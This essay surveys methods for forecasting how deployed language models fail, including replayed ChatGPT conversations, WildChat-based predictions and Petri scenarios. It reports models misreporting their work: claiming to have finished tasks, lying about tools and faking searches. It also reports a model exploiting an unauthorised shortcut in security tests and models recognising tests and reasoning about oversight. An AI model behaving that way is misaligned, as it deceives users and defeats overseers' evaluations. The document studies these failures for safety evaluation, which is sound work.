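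However, annotators may not think of the right dangers. None of Anthropic's early attackers asked for harmful code. Annotators' messages may also sound different from those of people in real trouble, who may mention it only in passing. A few real examples, used with permission, could help annotators write more realistic messages.

Logs of users' prompts have gaps too. Wang and colleagues added some prompts for summarising documents and extracting information, tasks that businesses need but ShareGPT's users seldom asked for. Users also can't supply examples of a use that doesn't exist yet, so OpenAI needed annotators to write instructions for the first version of InstructGPT.

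## Predicting how deployed models behave

Developers use prompts to test models as well as to train them. Before a release, they want to know how often the new model will, for example, help someone plan a crime or claim to have finished work it never did. The result depends on the mix of prompts, just as a reward model's average accuracy does:

failure rate = sum over request types of (share × failure rate on that type)

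Suppose a model writes disallowed sexual content in 1% of its replies to requests for explicit stories, and never otherwise. If these requests make up 1% of users' messages, the model fails on 0.01% of messages in use. A test set in which they make up 3% of messages would predict a rate of 0.03%. If annotators trying to get explicit stories wrote half the test messages, the predicted rate would be 0.5%. If annotators only asked for help with emails, the predicted rate would be zero.

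Researchers at OpenAI express such mistakes as an error factor:

error factor = the larger of (predicted / actual) and (actual / predicted)

Predicting 0.03% when the true rate is 0.01% is a threefold error, and so is the reverse. A perfect prediction has an error factor of 1. The researchers add half a failure to every count so that a count of zero doesn't make the factor infinite.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

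*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, which starts from conversations that people have already had with ChatGPT. The team picks user messages at random, deletes everything that came after each one, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of failure, from hate speech to lying about using a tool. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the team grades real conversations in the same way to check the forecasts.

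If the tenant had asked ChatGPT to take the apology out of her email, the new model would receive her pasted text, the old model's draft and that request. The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what she would have written back. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. The "actual" rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use, and probably miss many of the document tasks that annotators also leave out.

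OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

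Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and ChatGPT. To separate the effect of these differences from that of the prompts, they had GPT-5.4 answer two sets of messages, one from GPT-5.2 users and one from GPT-5.4 users. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's technical environment, the largest remaining error factor would have been about 2.5. Users' messages had apparently changed little enough between the two releases for the older ones to still predict well. Annotators' messages may differ from users' messages much more than the two sets differed from each other.

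### Difficult prompts and invented tests

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of messages from actual users that OpenAI chose because they had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on such prompts don't represent average use.

The difficult prompts were also a poor guide to whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases, a failure's actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For example, help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses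 concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult extremism prompts, while the rate in use kept changing. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The simulation's advantage in predicting exact rates was smaller. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates based on the difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of failure in GPT-5.4. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that each failure would be as common as in the previous model, though they usually were when the rate had changed a lot.

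This comparison covers only ways of selecting existing prompts. Williams and colleagues expected hand-written prompts to predict about as well as the difficult ones, but they didn't test any.

Invented tests can be even further from ordinary use, because their writers focus on what they expect to matter. In one test from the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI planted a tempting, unauthorised shortcut in some of its hardest computer-security tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked it in 55.4% of attempts. When the same model redid 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135%. The two figures cover different behaviour, and OpenAI designed the security test to see whether a model would cheat under pressure. As a forecast of serious misbehaviour in the staff's coding tasks, 55.4% would be about 400 times too high.

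Test writers can also miss failures altogether. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and probably no one would have thought to write a test for it beforehand. According to Williams and colleagues, an automatic search through replayed conversations would have found it before the release. Invented tests are still necessary for dangers too rare to appear in a sample. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

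### WildChat as a stand-in for private conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could use a public log instead. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) rewrite the last reply in each of about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, and GPT-5 graded the new replies for 19 kinds of failure. They then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model.

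The WildChat conversations seemed likely to give poor forecasts. They were two to three years old, and their writers had agreed to make them public. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. WildChat also has far more fiction and fewer health questions than ChatGPT.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were nevertheless within an average factor of 2.44 of the actual rate, compared with 1.75 when Williams and colleagues replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the actual rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 100.

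The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65. This is partly because the failures' rates span four orders of magnitude, so even a rough forecast can separate the common ones from the rare ones. Comparing models on the same failure is harder. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately for each failure, the average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the actual one was 0.57. In the companion paper, predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

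Testing on WildChat prompts did reveal at least one failure that the original conversations could hardly have contained. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on these old prompts as it did with ChatGPT's users. The behavior came from the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

The forecasts were worst for six failures connected with agents, models that carry out tasks using tools:

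- claiming to have completed work
- promising to continue in the background
- making up facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six failures than for the other 13. This number seems to come from a different calculation than the error factor, which cannot be below 1. If the six had error factors 37 times larger than the others, the average for the eight "misalignment" failures that include them would be much higher than the actual 3.6. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second statistical measure, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear. WildChat's users mostly chatted, and the log contains few situations in which a model could pretend to have run a program.

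Outside researchers usually can't see the private reasoning a model writes before it replies. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error factor only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of hidden uncertainty became about three times worse.

### Prompts that look like tests

A forecast can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. To check for this, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read complete conversations and say whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning behind GPT-5.2's own replies for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", meaning any discussion of how people oversee the model.

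| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
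| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from people trying out what a model could do or asking for help with schoolwork. Some visitors who came to LMSYS's website to compare models probably wrote such messages too.

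None of these tests consisted of everyday requests written by annotators, so it isn't clear how often a model would recognise those as tests. "Write a polite email to my landlord about a leak" doesn't look like a test question. But *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of questions for measuring this ability, asks whether an exchange shows "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups", and an annotator who must write clearly, avoid typos and invent her next message could easily produce a conversation without them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) doesn't resolve this either, because it compares WildChat with standard tests of mathematics, honesty and truthfulness.

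Real messages can look like tests when their subject is alarming. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real conversations and asked which one was the test. It tended to pick harmful requests from WildChat over ordinary coding sessions. But when Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model answered such requests, they mentioned a possible test in about 1% of cases.

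Replaying real conversations doesn't always keep a model from recognizing a test. In the coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between models. A second model also had to imitate the tool results, which may make these replays easier to recognize than replays of plain chats.

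It is less certain how much a model's recognition of a test distorts the results. Kissane and colleagues studied Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and supplies any tool results. They gave it real code, real tools and the standing instructions that developers write for their models. A judge comparing invented sessions with real ones then mistook the invented session for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic sessions.

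Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern. More realistic scenarios nearly halved the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested, while misbehaviour stayed broadly the same for most of the models tested. Some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that had become less obvious. Anthropic later announced Dish, an add-on that makes the tests more realistic by running them with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

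### Similar rankings from real and invented prompts

Petri's conversations are very different from WildChat's. A model writes them from short instructions that describe a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms someone. Petri's scores therefore can't serve as failure rates. Anthropic points out that their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour.

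Sheahan and Carroll nevertheless found that Petri and WildChat put models in almost the same order. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Petri scores for 11 of the models came from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post by an Anthropic researcher. For those 11, the rank correlation was 0.973 (1 would mean identical rankings), and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. If there were no ties, the only difference between the rankings was that one model had moved past two of its neighbours.

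Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri results, but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs how models act in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, which also appear in everyday chats. In that case, the agreement provides little evidence about rare and serious dangers.

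The choice of models may also have made agreement easier. Leike describes a large improvement in alignment during 2025 at several companies, so a ranking that includes older and newer models may partly follow their release dates. Any reasonable test might then produce a similar order. WildChat was much worse at ranking five OpenAI models on individual failures, where the differences were presumably smaller. The judge, GPT-5.4, may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the order.

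The result is still a reason not to dismiss invented prompts altogether. Developers may be able to tell which of two very different models is safer using conversations that no user would ever start, but to estimate how many users will meet a particular failure, they need conversations in realistic proportions.

### What annotators' prompts might predict

OpenAI's two studies support using logs to forecast how deployed models behave, even an old log from an unusual website. Neither study included prompts written by annotators, since users wrote the difficult prompts and a model wrote the Petri prompts, so the studies don't show how much worse forecasts from annotators' prompts would be.

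Annotators' prompts might work well for predicting some failures. For example, OpenAI tracks whether models claim to have possessions or experiences in the physical world. Anthropic warned HH's annotators not to reward a model for saying it had pets, so casual questions from annotators may be enough to produce such claims. OpenAI also tracks whether models encourage emotional dependence or reinforce someone's delusions. To elicit these failures, an annotator would have to imagine being lonely or deluded, and keep it up for long enough to influence the model.

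The size of a collection also limits which failures it can predict. A failure needs a true rate of about 3/N to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in N independent replies. With one new reply for each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations, the lowest rate that meets this threshold would be about 0.037%. Of the 20 failures that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, 13 were rarer than that. HH's roughly 40,000 conversations would lower the rate to about 0.0075%, but about 20 people wrote most of them, so they cover fewer separate situations than one would expect from their number. Having a model answer each prompt many times would help researchers find failures that the collected requests occasionally cause, but not failures that depend on a request no annotator thought of.

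OpenAI could measure the difference by replaying the help conversations from HH or OpenAssistant with the same models and graders, then comparing the error factor with WildChat's 2.44. Outside researchers could generate and grade the replies themselves, but they would need the actual failure rates from OpenAI.
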